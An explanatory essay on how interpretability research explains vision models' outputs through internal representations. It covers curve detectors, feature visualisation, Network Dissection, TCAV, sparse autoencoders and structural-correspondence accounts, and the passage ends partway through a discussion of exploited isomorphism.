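# What interpretability must show about the representations that guide a vision model's outputs

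## What it means to say that a vision model represents something

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs by examining its internal workings. Most of its explanations are about representation. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explaining a network's behaviour by the features it picks up means explaining it by what its internal parts stand for.

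A vision model is a neural network that takes in or produces images. The best-known kind is the classifier, which labels images. Self-supervised encoders learn from unlabelled images to turn an image into numbers that other programs can use. The term also covers image generators and 3D reconstruction models.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a street "car", and three people explain why. The first says that a wheel detector inside the network fired. The second says that the network's internal states mirrored the layout of the street, and that the network derived the label from this internal layout. The third says that a statistical cue nobody has a word for determined the label. These explanations differ in what they assume about the network.

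### From image to activations

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each performing a fairly simple calculation on the previous layer's results. A layer's activation, or internal state, is the list of numbers it computes for a given input. Each entry in the list is a unit, which many papers call a neuron.

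In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, each unit takes input from only a small neighbourhood. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) describes the steps. The unit takes a weighted average over a few units of an earlier layer, a threshold sets low values to zero, and a pooling step combines groups of units. The network applies the same weights at every position, so a pattern of weights that responds to a curve in one part of the image responds to the same curve anywhere else. Units in later layers depend on larger areas of the image and on more complicated arrangements. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces such arrangements in the image classifier InceptionV1. It describes a unit in a middle-to-late layer that responds to cars, with input weights that favour wheels in the lower part of the area it covers and car windows in the upper part.

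Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues described the newer design, the vision transformer, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. A learned linear projection turns each patch into a vector of fixed length, and the model adds to it a learned vector for the patch's position. The model also includes one extra vector in the sequence, which belongs to no patch. In each layer, self-attention mixes a weighted share of all the other vectors into each vector, and a small network then processes each vector separately. At the end, a classifier reads the extra vector and computes a score for every label. The smallest model in the paper, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per vector, so one layer's activation for the street photograph consists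 of 197 vectors of 768 numbers, or 151,296 numbers in total.

A convolutional network has two-dimensional neighbourhoods built into every layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a vision transformer's position vectors carry no information about two-dimensional position when training begins, so the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from the data.

The other kinds of vision model also use layers and activations, but their outputs are more detailed than a label. A diffusion image generator, the common type that *InfGen* (2025) describes, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a clear image remains. A 3D reconstruction model such as the one in *VGGT* (2025) takes one to hundreds of views of a scene and computes the camera parameters, the distances to the visible surfaces and the 3D positions of points on those surfaces.

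An activation can also be seen as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and much interpretability research studies directions in that space. Olah and colleagues define a direction as a linear combination of the units in a layer. If the activation is the list a₁, …, aₙ and the direction is the list of weights d₁, …, dₙ, then the sum a₁d₁ + … + aₙdₙ measures how far the activation lies along that direction. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

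The general case matters because a signal need not sit in one unit. In InceptionV1, the layer after the car unit has no equally clean car unit, because the network spreads the car signal over several units that otherwise respond mostly to dogs. A researcher who searched that layer one unit at a time would probably miss the signal, but a well-chosen direction could recover it.

### Vehicle and content

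Researchers usually say that a network represents "features", but they use the word both for parts of the network and for properties of the image or the things in it. Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collected examples. In *Zoom In*, "features are connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but the same essay mentions neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", which are features of the dog. Williams found the reverse in a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who mostly apply the word to properties of the image, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but also call curve detectors features. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah gives both meanings in close succession, saying that a feature is most easily thought of as a neuron and that it is also "some kind of articulable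 property of the input". The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, that is, a number computed from the image, which falls somewhere between the two meanings.

Philosophers distinguish between a representation's vehicle, which is the part or pattern inside the system that represents something, and its content, which is what it represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. In the first explanation of the label "car", the vehicle is some unit or direction and the content is "wheel". It is therefore clearer to use "feature" for the property of the image and "unit" or "direction" for the internal part.

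Distinguishing the vehicle from the content matters because a researcher can be right about the first and wrong about the second, for example by finding the exact unit that raised the score for "car" but misdescribing what it represents. Poldrack describes the same problem in neuroscience. Primary visual cortex responds strongly when a person sees a natural scene on a computer screen, but this response alone doesn't show whether the area detects scenes, edges, patches of colour or pictures on computer screens. The content of a unit that fires at the street photograph could likewise be "wheel", "dark circle" or "grey surface low in the picture". Experimenters narrow the options by breaking the stimulus into simpler parts and varying them. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether content is ultimately fixed by the vehicle's relation to its inputs, its effect on behaviour or something else,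 and Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability has inherited this question.

### When a state represents a property

In machine learning, "representation" often means no more than "activation". In that sense every state of every layer is a representation, so calling a state one explains nothing. In the strictest sense, a representation is a state with flexible content that a system can call up when the thing it stands for is absent. *What are we talking about?*, an essay in The Transmitter by sixteen neuroscientists, philosophers and cognitive scientists, finds the whole range of senses in use. The sixteen writers disagree on the best definition, and they doubt that the word adds much when it only reports that task-relevant information is distributed across an artificial network.

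Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed a standard that lies between these extremes. She wrote about language models but meant her arguments to hold for neural networks widely. Take a system that performs a task, and cut it at some layer. The part before the cut turns each input into an activation, and the part after the cut turns the activation into an output. The activations that the layer produces across the inputs of the task represent a property if three conditions hold:

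- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property for some input.

For the wheel explanation, the task is to label photographs and the property is whether a wheel is in view. Harding interprets the first condition using information theory. The information that the activations h carry about the property Z is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. If half the photographs contain a wheel, the initial uncertainty is one bit. Activations that always revealed whether there was a wheel would carry the whole bit, and activations that varied independently of wheels would carry none. Only the pattern of activations across many photographs can carry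 information in this sense, so a single activation can't be interpreted on its own.

Information alone is cheap, since a layer will carry information about many things that play no part in the label. The second condition therefore requires that the later layers raise the score for "car" because of what the state carries about wheels. (Researchers check the first condition by training small models to read the property off the activations, and the second by altering the activations and watching the output.)

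The third condition is meant to explain failures. Suppose the photograph shows a round café table and no car, but the wheel unit fires anyway and the model outputs "car". If the unit's content is "wheel", the state was wrong, and that error led to the wrong label. On Harding's account, a state is incorrect when it leads the later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. This usually makes the output worse, though not always.

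Other writers accept the first two conditions more readily than the last. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation off its list because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the condition as redundant for its purpose of identifying beliefs. One reason to keep it for images is that, without the possibility of error, an author can redefine the content after every surprise as "whatever makes this unit fire", and then the café table counts against no explanation. *Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding makes representation less general by tying it to a task. A wheel unit may contribute to both the "bicycle" and "wheelbarrow" labels, and her criteria require a separate argument for each task. Harding offers the three conditions as building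 blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

Neuroscientists have arrived at a similar list in a different way. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence for representation that the field accepts into four kinds. A neural response is sensitive to a feature if the feature can be inferred from the response, and specific to it if changes in the feature account for most of the changes in the response. The response is invariant to other features if changing them makes no difference to it while the feature of interest is held fixed, and it is functional if later processes use it.

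Sensitivity corresponds to Harding's first condition and functionality to her second. Specificity and invariance have no direct counterpart on her list, but they help to determine what a state represents. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, an experimenter who tests only apples that turn red as they ripen can't tell a response to colour from a response to ripeness. Distinguishing them requires apples that stay green when ripe. Similarly, most photographs of cars contain tarmac, so a state that tracks tarmac will carry plenty of information about cars in those photographs but will fail to respond to a car in a meadow. The four headings include no separate condition about error, although Pohl and colleagues allow that representations may be inaccurate, as when a person who knows little about trees mistakes another species for a beech. They offer the scheme as a way to organise evidence,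 not as an answer to the philosophical question of what a representation is.

### What the three explanations of "car" assume

The wheel explanation is the most specific. It requires a detector, meaning a unit or direction that switches on when a wheel is present and whose relations to other states play no role in what it represents. The detector has to represent "wheel", so it should stay off for café tables and clock faces, or count as mistaken if it switches on for them. The later layers have to raise the score for "car" because the detector is on. The explanation also depends on the assumption that the network, at this point at least, sorts images by a category people already have a word for.

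The layout explanation rests on a structural correspondence, a mapping from internal states to things in the scene in which relations among the states match relations among the things. It also claims that the later layers depend on those relations. It doesn't require any state that a person could name. Poldrack describes two kinds of structural correspondence in the brain. Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of what the eye sees. Place cells in the hippocampus each fire most when an animal is in a particular spot, and although cells for nearby spots need not be near each other in the brain, their activity still varies systematically with the animal's position. Either kind would be enough for a vision model, but the correspondence has to be with the street. The grid of patches reproduces only the layout of the photograph, in which a car across the road and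 a toy car held close to the lens can fill the same patches.

The nameless cue presents a different difficulty. Olah and colleagues believe that most units are understandable, but they acknowledge a sceptical literature according to which networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns that people cannot perceive. To explain an output by such a cue is to claim that the cue raised the score, and also that neither a recognisable feature nor a match with the scene did. The second claim is hard to establish, because a cue that nobody can name now may be named later. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by units that they now call high-low frequency detectors. These respond where fine detail on one side meets smooth texture on the other, and they seem to help locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. Harding's criteria are also awkward to apply to a nameless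 cue, since they start from labels for the property, and nobody can label photographs for a property that nobody can describe. The state might still carry information, affect the output and mislead the network when the cue appears in a picture without a car.

More than one of these explanations could be true of the same photograph. A wheel detector may supply some of the many contributions to a label's score, while an unnamed cue supplies others. The disagreement is then about which contributes most, and how much of the score an explanation has to account for.

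Three general views correspond to the three explanations. One is that an explanation of a vision model's output must identify features that people recognise. Another is that relations among the model's internal states need only match relations in the scene, provided the model uses the match. The third is that the states behind the outputs may fit neither description. The evidence bears on three disputed questions: whether the features that models use match human ones, whether structural correspondence is so easy to find that it explains little, and whether a state guides the output, meaning that it causes the output because of the content the explanation assigns to it.

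## The view that explanations need features people can recognise

The best-known statement of this view comes from Olah and colleagues, who made three claims about vision models in 2020. The first is that the basic parts of a network are features, which are directions in a layer's activations, and that a typical feature responds to something a person can describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second is that people who understand the features in two neighbouring layers should be able to read the weights between them as an algorithm. A small group of features, together with the weights that connect them, is called a circuit. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models, including models that learn different tasks.

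Olah and colleagues call their claims "deliberately speculative" and modelled them on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. The evidence for their own first two claims comes mostly from close study of one classifier, InceptionV1. They call their evidence for the third, universality, anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several other networks, but these are simple features from early layers, and the group had not yet compared networks systematically.

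### Curves and cars

Curve detectors are the most thoroughly studied case. They sit in an early layer of InceptionV1 and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a particular orientation, and together they cover the full circle. In *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata and his co-authors distinguish several possible meanings of "this unit detects curves". It might mean that the unit fires because of curves themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany them. It might also mean that the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, or that it has no important second function.

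The first of these needed care, because many of the photographs that excite one curve unit most strongly are pictures of clocks. Without seeing the unit's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand according to whether they contained a curve in the right orientation. His labels matched the activations well when the unit fired strongly. But it usually fires weakly or not at all, and many of the images that excited it weakly were ones he had marked as having no curve. When the team weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute much of the remainder to labelling errors, because a further analysis of what had excited the unit revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but they are using an analysis of the unit to correct the labels that were meant to test it.

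For more control, the team rendered artificial curves and varied their radius and orientation. Some of these simple drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. But barely perceptible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations.

The weights are a different kind of evidence. A curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. These weights are arranged along the shape of a curve, and at each position they favour detectors whose orientation matches the curve's tangent. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small artificial network by hand in this pattern, and its units responded to synthetic curves much as the originals did. The copy probably would not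 have worked if they had misunderstood the algorithm.

The car unit, which combines windows above with wheels below, extends the same idea to objects. Olah and colleagues call circuits falsifiable because anyone who understands one should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. If the car unit depends on wheels, weakening the weights that connect it to wheel features should reduce its response to cars.

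The approach works less well in the next layer, where dog units also carry the car signal. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves space. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still recover which of the two was present. Superposition makes the network harder to interpret, however. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings.

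### A claim about models and a claim about explanations

The strong form of this view is that a vision model must contain states that represent things people recognise. The weak form is that an explanation of the model's output must use terms people recognise, whatever the states themselves are like. The first of the three claims is closer to the strong form, although it describes what is typical, not what is necessary. Olah and colleagues also intend their claims partly as advice about how to study networks, which is closer to the weak form.

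In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) state the weak form mathematically. They describe the model's states as points in one space, E_m, and human concepts as points in another, E_h, so an interpretation is a function g: E_m → E_h. They accept that g may fail to explain some of the model's states and can't cover every human concept. An interpretation can be useful even if no single feature of the model matches the human concept it uses.

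The practical argument for the weak form is that people can't check an explanation they don't understand. Suppose someone explains the label "car" by reporting that a certain direction had a value of 3.4. The report may be accurate, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do with the next photograph. If the explanation is that the direction detects wheels, then it should respond to bicycles but not when snow hides a car's wheels, and people can test this with photographs.

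Being able to check an explanation also helps people correct the model. Kim and colleagues studied a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. The model often graded mild cases as moderate. Their method indicated that the model was treating a type of aneurysm, which doctors associate with a more severe grade, as evidence for the mild grade. After seeing this result, a doctor said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. She could hardly have made that judgement from a list of activations.

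This argument doesn't establish the strong form of the view. The doctor needed a description in medical terms, but the model could have produced its grades from states that fit those terms only roughly. Researchers who have measurements of a scene can also test some explanations by computer, without anyone recognising anything in a picture. The argument is therefore strongest when a user of the model has to judge the explanation.

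### Making pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation generates an image that makes a chosen unit or direction respond as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert popularised the current version in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Starting from random noise, a program computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the response, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats this many times. The network's weights stay fixed.

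Without constraints, this process tends to produce fine, repetitive patterns that mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints, in effect looking for the image x that maximises a(x) − λR(x), where a(x) is the activation, R(x) penalises unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the method, lists the usual constraints: shifting, rotating or scaling the image slightly between steps, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or using a second network trained to model natural images.

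Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how visualisations of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, progress from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. Olah and colleagues regard the pictures as causal evidence, because the program added everything in them to make the unit fire more. But according to Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, much of the tuning aims to remove fine patterns that people find unintelligible and that units often respond to strongly. Some of the intelligibility therefore comes from the method's constraints, so a recognisable picture is weaker evidence for the strong form than it first appears.

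Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raised a more serious doubt about the reliability of feature visualisation. They call a visualisation method unreliable if somebody can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. To test feature visualisation, they added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images the method produces and treats the two differently. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they altered the visualisations of the whole final layer in this way, the network's accuracy on the ImageNet test fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, they gave all 512 units in one layer of another classifier nearly the same visualisation without changing the classifier's accuracy.

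Geirhos and colleagues also looked at ordinary networks, since few people have a reason to sabotage one like this. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the layers as photographs of cats do. They found that visualisations largely activate different units. They also proved that the method is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which excludes networks whose workings are unknown. They still consider it a useful tool, but their results undermine claims about how a unit handles photographs when those claims rest on a visualisation alone. Claims about the curve detectors have other support, including the hand-sorted photographs, the drawings and the weights.

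Since then, researchers have looked for ways to keep generated images closer to real ones. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a trade-off between optimising images and retrieving photographs. Optimised images can excite a unit strongly but look unlike anything in nature. Retrieving the photographs that excite the unit most avoids this problem, but when strong responses are rare, most of the photographs above any given threshold lie only just above it. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of the examples and appear to change what the unit means.

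Their alternative uses every natural image but gives more weight to those that excite the unit. If p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) is the activation it produces, they sample images from

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β·s(x)) / Z,

where β sets how much the activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one differs least from natural images on a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the advantage over a threshold in a two-dimensional toy problem and used a diffusion image generator to apply the idea to DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder. The samples should be easier to interpret, but a person still has to look at them and decide what they have in common.

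### Matching units to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues left that decision to a computer. They assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel, and added labels for colours. They then measured how well each unit of a convolutional network picks out the region belonging to each labelled concept.

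The method first runs every image through the network and records the unit's activation at every position. It sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed. It then enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. Finally, it compares this active area M with the labelled area L for a concept:

score = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

which is the area the two share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The actual score adds up the shared areas over the whole collection before dividing by the sum of the combined areas.

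Suppose that in a single image the unit's active area is 40 pixels, the area labelled "wheel" is 60 pixels, and they overlap in 20. The combined area is 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 pixels, so the score is 20/80 = 0.25. A perfect match would score 1. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This is a lenient standard: with the same two areas, an overlap of four pixels would be enough, because 4/96 is about 0.042. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the choice matters little for comparing networks. However, a score just above the cut-off is weak evidence of what any one unit represents.

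One of their experiments tests whether single units are easier to interpret than mixtures of units. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier that they had trained to recognise scenes, and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of the same units. This is a rotation of the activation space, so it loses no information, and a later layer that reverses it will produce exactly the same outputs. Yet the number of different concepts that the method matched to a unit fell by 80%.

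If recognisable features lay in every direction, a rotation would have swapped some for others and left the total about the same. The drop suggests that training lines up single units with things people can name, which supports studying a network unit by unit. It also counts against one version of the strong form, because two networks with identical outputs can differ greatly in how many of their units people can name. Bau and colleagues conclude that good performance neither guarantees this kind of interpretability nor requires it. A defender of the strong form can reply that the original directions still exist in the rotated network but no longer match its units. That reply works, but researchers who accept it can no longer rely on single units and have the harder task of finding the right directions.

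### Testing a concept someone has in mind

A concept activation vector is a direction in a model's activations meant to correspond to a concept chosen in advance. In the version by Kim and colleagues, a researcher who wants to know whether stripes matter to the label "zebra" collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then records the activations both sets produce at some layer. The researcher trains a simple classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

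The next step is to see how the score for "zebra" reacts to a small move in that direction. If f(x) is the layer's activation for photograph x, and h(f(x)) is the score that the later layers compute for "zebra", then the sensitivity of the score to the concept is

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

A positive value means that a slightly more "striped" activation would raise the score. The method's name, TCAV, stands for testing with concept activation vectors, and its final score is the share of photographs in a class for which the sensitivity is positive:

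TCAV = (number of photographs x in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of photographs in the class).

If 90 out of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.9. The score doesn't depend on how large the sensitivities are, so 90 tiny ones count as much as 90 large ones. It also describes how the output would respond to a small change, which doesn't show that stripes produced the label in a given photograph.

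Any two sets of pictures will yield some direction, even if the "concept" is a random set of images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, the value expected for a meaningless direction. In one layer, this test removed a spuriously high score for "dotted" in zebras. Several of the concepts that passed had never been used as labels in training the networks, such as red for fire engines and arms for dumbbells. The dumbbell result used only 30 pictures per concept. They also found associations that developers would want to know about, such as one between the concept "female" and the label "apron".

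To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and its accuracy on images without captions showed roughly which one it relied on. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, what a network relied on varied with how reliable its captions had been. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. This is better validation than most methods of the period had, though a caption and a picture are much easier to tell apart than fur and the outline of an animal.

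### Finding directions without a list of concepts

Network Dissection and TCAV can only find concepts that someone thought to include, and because of superposition, many features may not sit on single units. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address both problems by learning a large set of directions from the activations alone. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an activation is a sum of directions from a large set, these directions are nearly at right angles to one another, and each corresponds to a concept people can interpret.

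An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation e, for example the vector for one image patch, and computes a longer list of numbers z, called the code:

z = σ(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc).

The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

ê = W_dec z + b_pre.

Training sets the weight matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b_enc. The other offset, b_pre, usually holds a typical activation. The function σ is nonlinear, and a common choice sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one learned direction, so the second equation rewrites the activation as a weighted sum of directions, with the numbers in z as the weights. The vector e has p numbers and z has m. Usually m is much larger than p, so the SAE has more directions than the layer has units.

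With so many directions available, there are many ways to rebuild an activation. The sparsity constraint narrows the choice by letting only a few directions contribute to any one activation: ‖z‖₀ ≤ K, where ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in z and K is far smaller than m. Some designs enforce this limit directly, and others encourage sparsity with a penalty in the training objective. Ideally, a patch showing the corner of a parked car would be represented by some amount of "wheel", "tarmac" and "shiny metal", with thousands of other directions at zero.

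This training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few directions. It does not measure whether people can recognise those directions, though researchers hope they will. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that a large set of directions, sparsity and near-right angles between directions are at most necessary for the hypothesis to hold, and do not guarantee that anyone can interpret the result. The last part of the hypothesis, which is essentially the strong form of the view stated mathematically, needs separate evidence.

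To look for it, they adapted a test used on language models. A language model receives captions of patches from five images that strongly activate an SAE direction, along with each patch's activation, and proposes a concept that fits. Using only this concept and the captions, it then predicts the activations for ten further images, half of them random. The direction's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In a small survey, the model's scores on individual images roughly correlated with those of human participants.

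They ran the test on 27 combinations of SAE design, vision model and data set. The SAEs reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variance, but the average score ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. A second measure of interpretability, based on how similar the images that activate a direction most strongly are to each other, was also low and did not correlate with the first. Some directions scored well above average, including one for water and one for branches.

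It is hard to judge the hypothesis from these figures. Captions lose visual detail, so a low score may be due to a poor caption rather than an obscure direction, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. Also, none of the 27 SAEs was both sparse and had directions nearly at right angles to each other. The simplest design had fairly distinct directions but used about half of them for every activation. The sparsest design used less than 1% of its directions at a time, but some of these were nearly duplicates. The study therefore shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence of interpretability, but not whether SAEs that met all the conditions would do better. We also can't tell from its scores whether an SAE trained on a random network would do as well, or whether changing a direction would change the model's output.

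Other researchers doubt the hypothesis. Chiaburu and colleagues cite recent arguments that some concepts occupy curved surfaces or spaces of several dimensions in the activations, so a single direction could capture these concepts only in part.

### Whether examples can settle what a unit represents

All of these methods connect a unit or direction to a concept through examples, whether photographs, labelled regions or generated images. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that examples can't do this reliably. He distinguishes a concept's extension, which is all the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes its connections to other concepts (a cat is an animal and usually has fur). A set of examples is only part of an extension, and many different meanings fit the same part.

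Räz's main example is a network that learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. A later study by Bau's group had identified a unit for "airplane" in it. People see planes in the regions that excite the unit, but the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Every region that contains a plane also contains such a tube, so the examples fit both descriptions. Räz compares this to what the philosopher W. V. O. Quine called the indeterminacy of reference, the problem that we can't tell exactly what a word refers to just from the things present when it is used. The original Network Dissection study contains a disagreement of the same kind, in which the program labelled one unit "crosswalk" while a person had described it as "horizontal lines".

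Automatic labels have a second problem, which Räz takes from Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument. The best explanation on a limited list may still be false, because the true one may not be on the list. Network Dissection always returns the best match among its labelled concepts, so a unit that responds to something else will get a low score or the wrong name.

TCAV does better on this point because its users can add as many examples as they like, but in practice their collections are small and contain other associations. Kim and colleagues trained a direction on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, and the top three were pinstripes. They suggest a connection with the ties and suits that executives wear. If so, a high score for the concept "CEO" might mostly reflect clothing.

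This weakens the two forms of the view to different degrees. Someone who holds the weak form wants an explanation that lets people predict what the model will do, and "plane" and "shiny tube with bars" give the same predictions until the model is given an image that fits only one of them, such as a polished tanker lorry. The strong form holds that the network represents planes, and the examples alone can't support that claim over the alternative.

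Räz suggests two remedies. The first is to combine methods with independent weaknesses. If TCAV and feature visualisation both point to the same concept, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, because feature visualisation depends on an optimisation procedure that TCAV doesn't use. This helps against errors peculiar to one method, but less against the plane and the tube, since a person also has to interpret the visualisation and may see a plane in it for the same reason as before.

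The other remedy is to build synthetic images in which researchers control and label the parts and textures as well as the objects. They could then show the network a plane without the bars, or a barred tube that isn't a plane. Researchers studying curve detectors already did this on a small scale, using drawings in which angles gradually became curves. A curve is easy to draw because it has a radius, an orientation and little else, but a plane has many parts. Räz expects finding a principled way to choose and label them to be one of the main challenges.

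Another reply is that the network's weights are evidence of what a unit represents. On Räz's own account, part of a concept's meaning lies in its connections to other concepts, and a circuit is evidence about such connections. If the "airplane" unit receives strong input from units for wings and tail fins, and feeds into the scores for "airfield" and "hangar", then "plane" becomes a better description than "shiny tube". But this evidence depends on having identified the wing and tail-fin units correctly, which raises the same question one layer down. Curve detectors are close enough to the image that researchers can trace their connections back to the pixels. For units deep in a network, they have to rely on many intermediate identifications, each of which could be wrong.

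## The view that structural correspondence with the scene is enough

On the second view, a vision model's internal states can represent a scene in the way a road map represents cities. The dots on the map look nothing like cities, but a driver can use them to plan a journey from Paris to Berlin because the distances between the dots match the distances between the cities and the driver relies on those distances when choosing a route. The explanation depends on how the states relate to one another, so it doesn't require settling whether a single unit stands for "plane" or "shiny tube".

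Philosophers including Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, William Ramsey and Nicholas Shea developed this account mainly for brains. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* defines a structural representation as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence between a set of vehicles and a target domain to accomplish a task. The usual example is the rat's hippocampus. Place cells for nearby spots tend to fire together, and rats seem to rely on this pattern when they look for food in a maze without landmarks.

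### A mapping that preserves relations

Artiga takes a formal definition of structural correspondence from Shea. Let v₁, …, vₙ be internal states and R a relation that can hold between two of them. Let R* be a relation that can hold between two things in the scene. The states correspond to the things if some function f assigns a thing to each state so that, for every i and j,

R(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ R*(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

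That is, two states stand in the internal relation exactly when the things assigned to them stand in the external one.

Suppose a photograph shows a bollard 2 metres from the camera, a bicycle at 4 metres and a car at 8 metres. In some layer, the patches showing these objects have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 along a certain direction. The function f maps 0.1 to the bollard, 0.2 to the bicycle and 0.4 to the car. If R is "is smaller than" and R* is "is nearer than", the definition holds for every pair. Each value is also the distance in metres divided by 20, so the relative sizes of the distances and of the gaps between them match too.

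If the values for distances of 2, 4 and 8 metres were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, they would still preserve the order of the distances but no longer their ratios. The steps between the values would be equal, although the gaps are 2 and 4 metres. Each equal step would instead correspond to a doubling of the distance. The claim that a model's states "mirror the layout" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which relation among the states corresponds to which relation in the scene. These relations can be of different kinds. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, stresses that the mapping has to preserve only the pattern of relations, so differences between numbers can correspond to distances in metres, just as joint firing corresponds to nearness in the rat.

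### What it takes to exploit the match

Structural correspondences are so common that they can't amount to representation on their own. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, concluded that a correspondence can help to determine what a system's states represent only if the system uses it.

Suppose the model has to decide whether two of the objects are more than 3 metres apart in depth. A later layer could check whether their values differ by more than 3/20, or 0.15. The values for the bicycle and the car differ by 0.2, so the answer is yes, and they are in fact 4 metres apart. The values for the bollard and the bicycle differ by 0.1, so the answer is no, and they are in fact 2 metres apart. The layer gives the right answers because differences between the values are proportional to differences in depth.

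Now suppose the model only has to warn about any object within 3 metres. A later layer could compare each value with 0.15 and would correctly warn only about the bollard. The values and their correspondence with the street are the same as before, but this layer never compares one value with another. A researcher who looked only at the activations could not tell the two cases apart.

Williams, drawing on Shea, divides exploitation into two conditions. Causal sensitivity means that the relations among the states affect later processing. Shea's example of a failure is the colour of neurons. Slight differences in hue might happen to match some relation among things in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to hue. Success relevance means that the system does better at its task when the correspondence is closer. Williams imagines that distances in the activation space of a frog's brain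 match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to those internal distances, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

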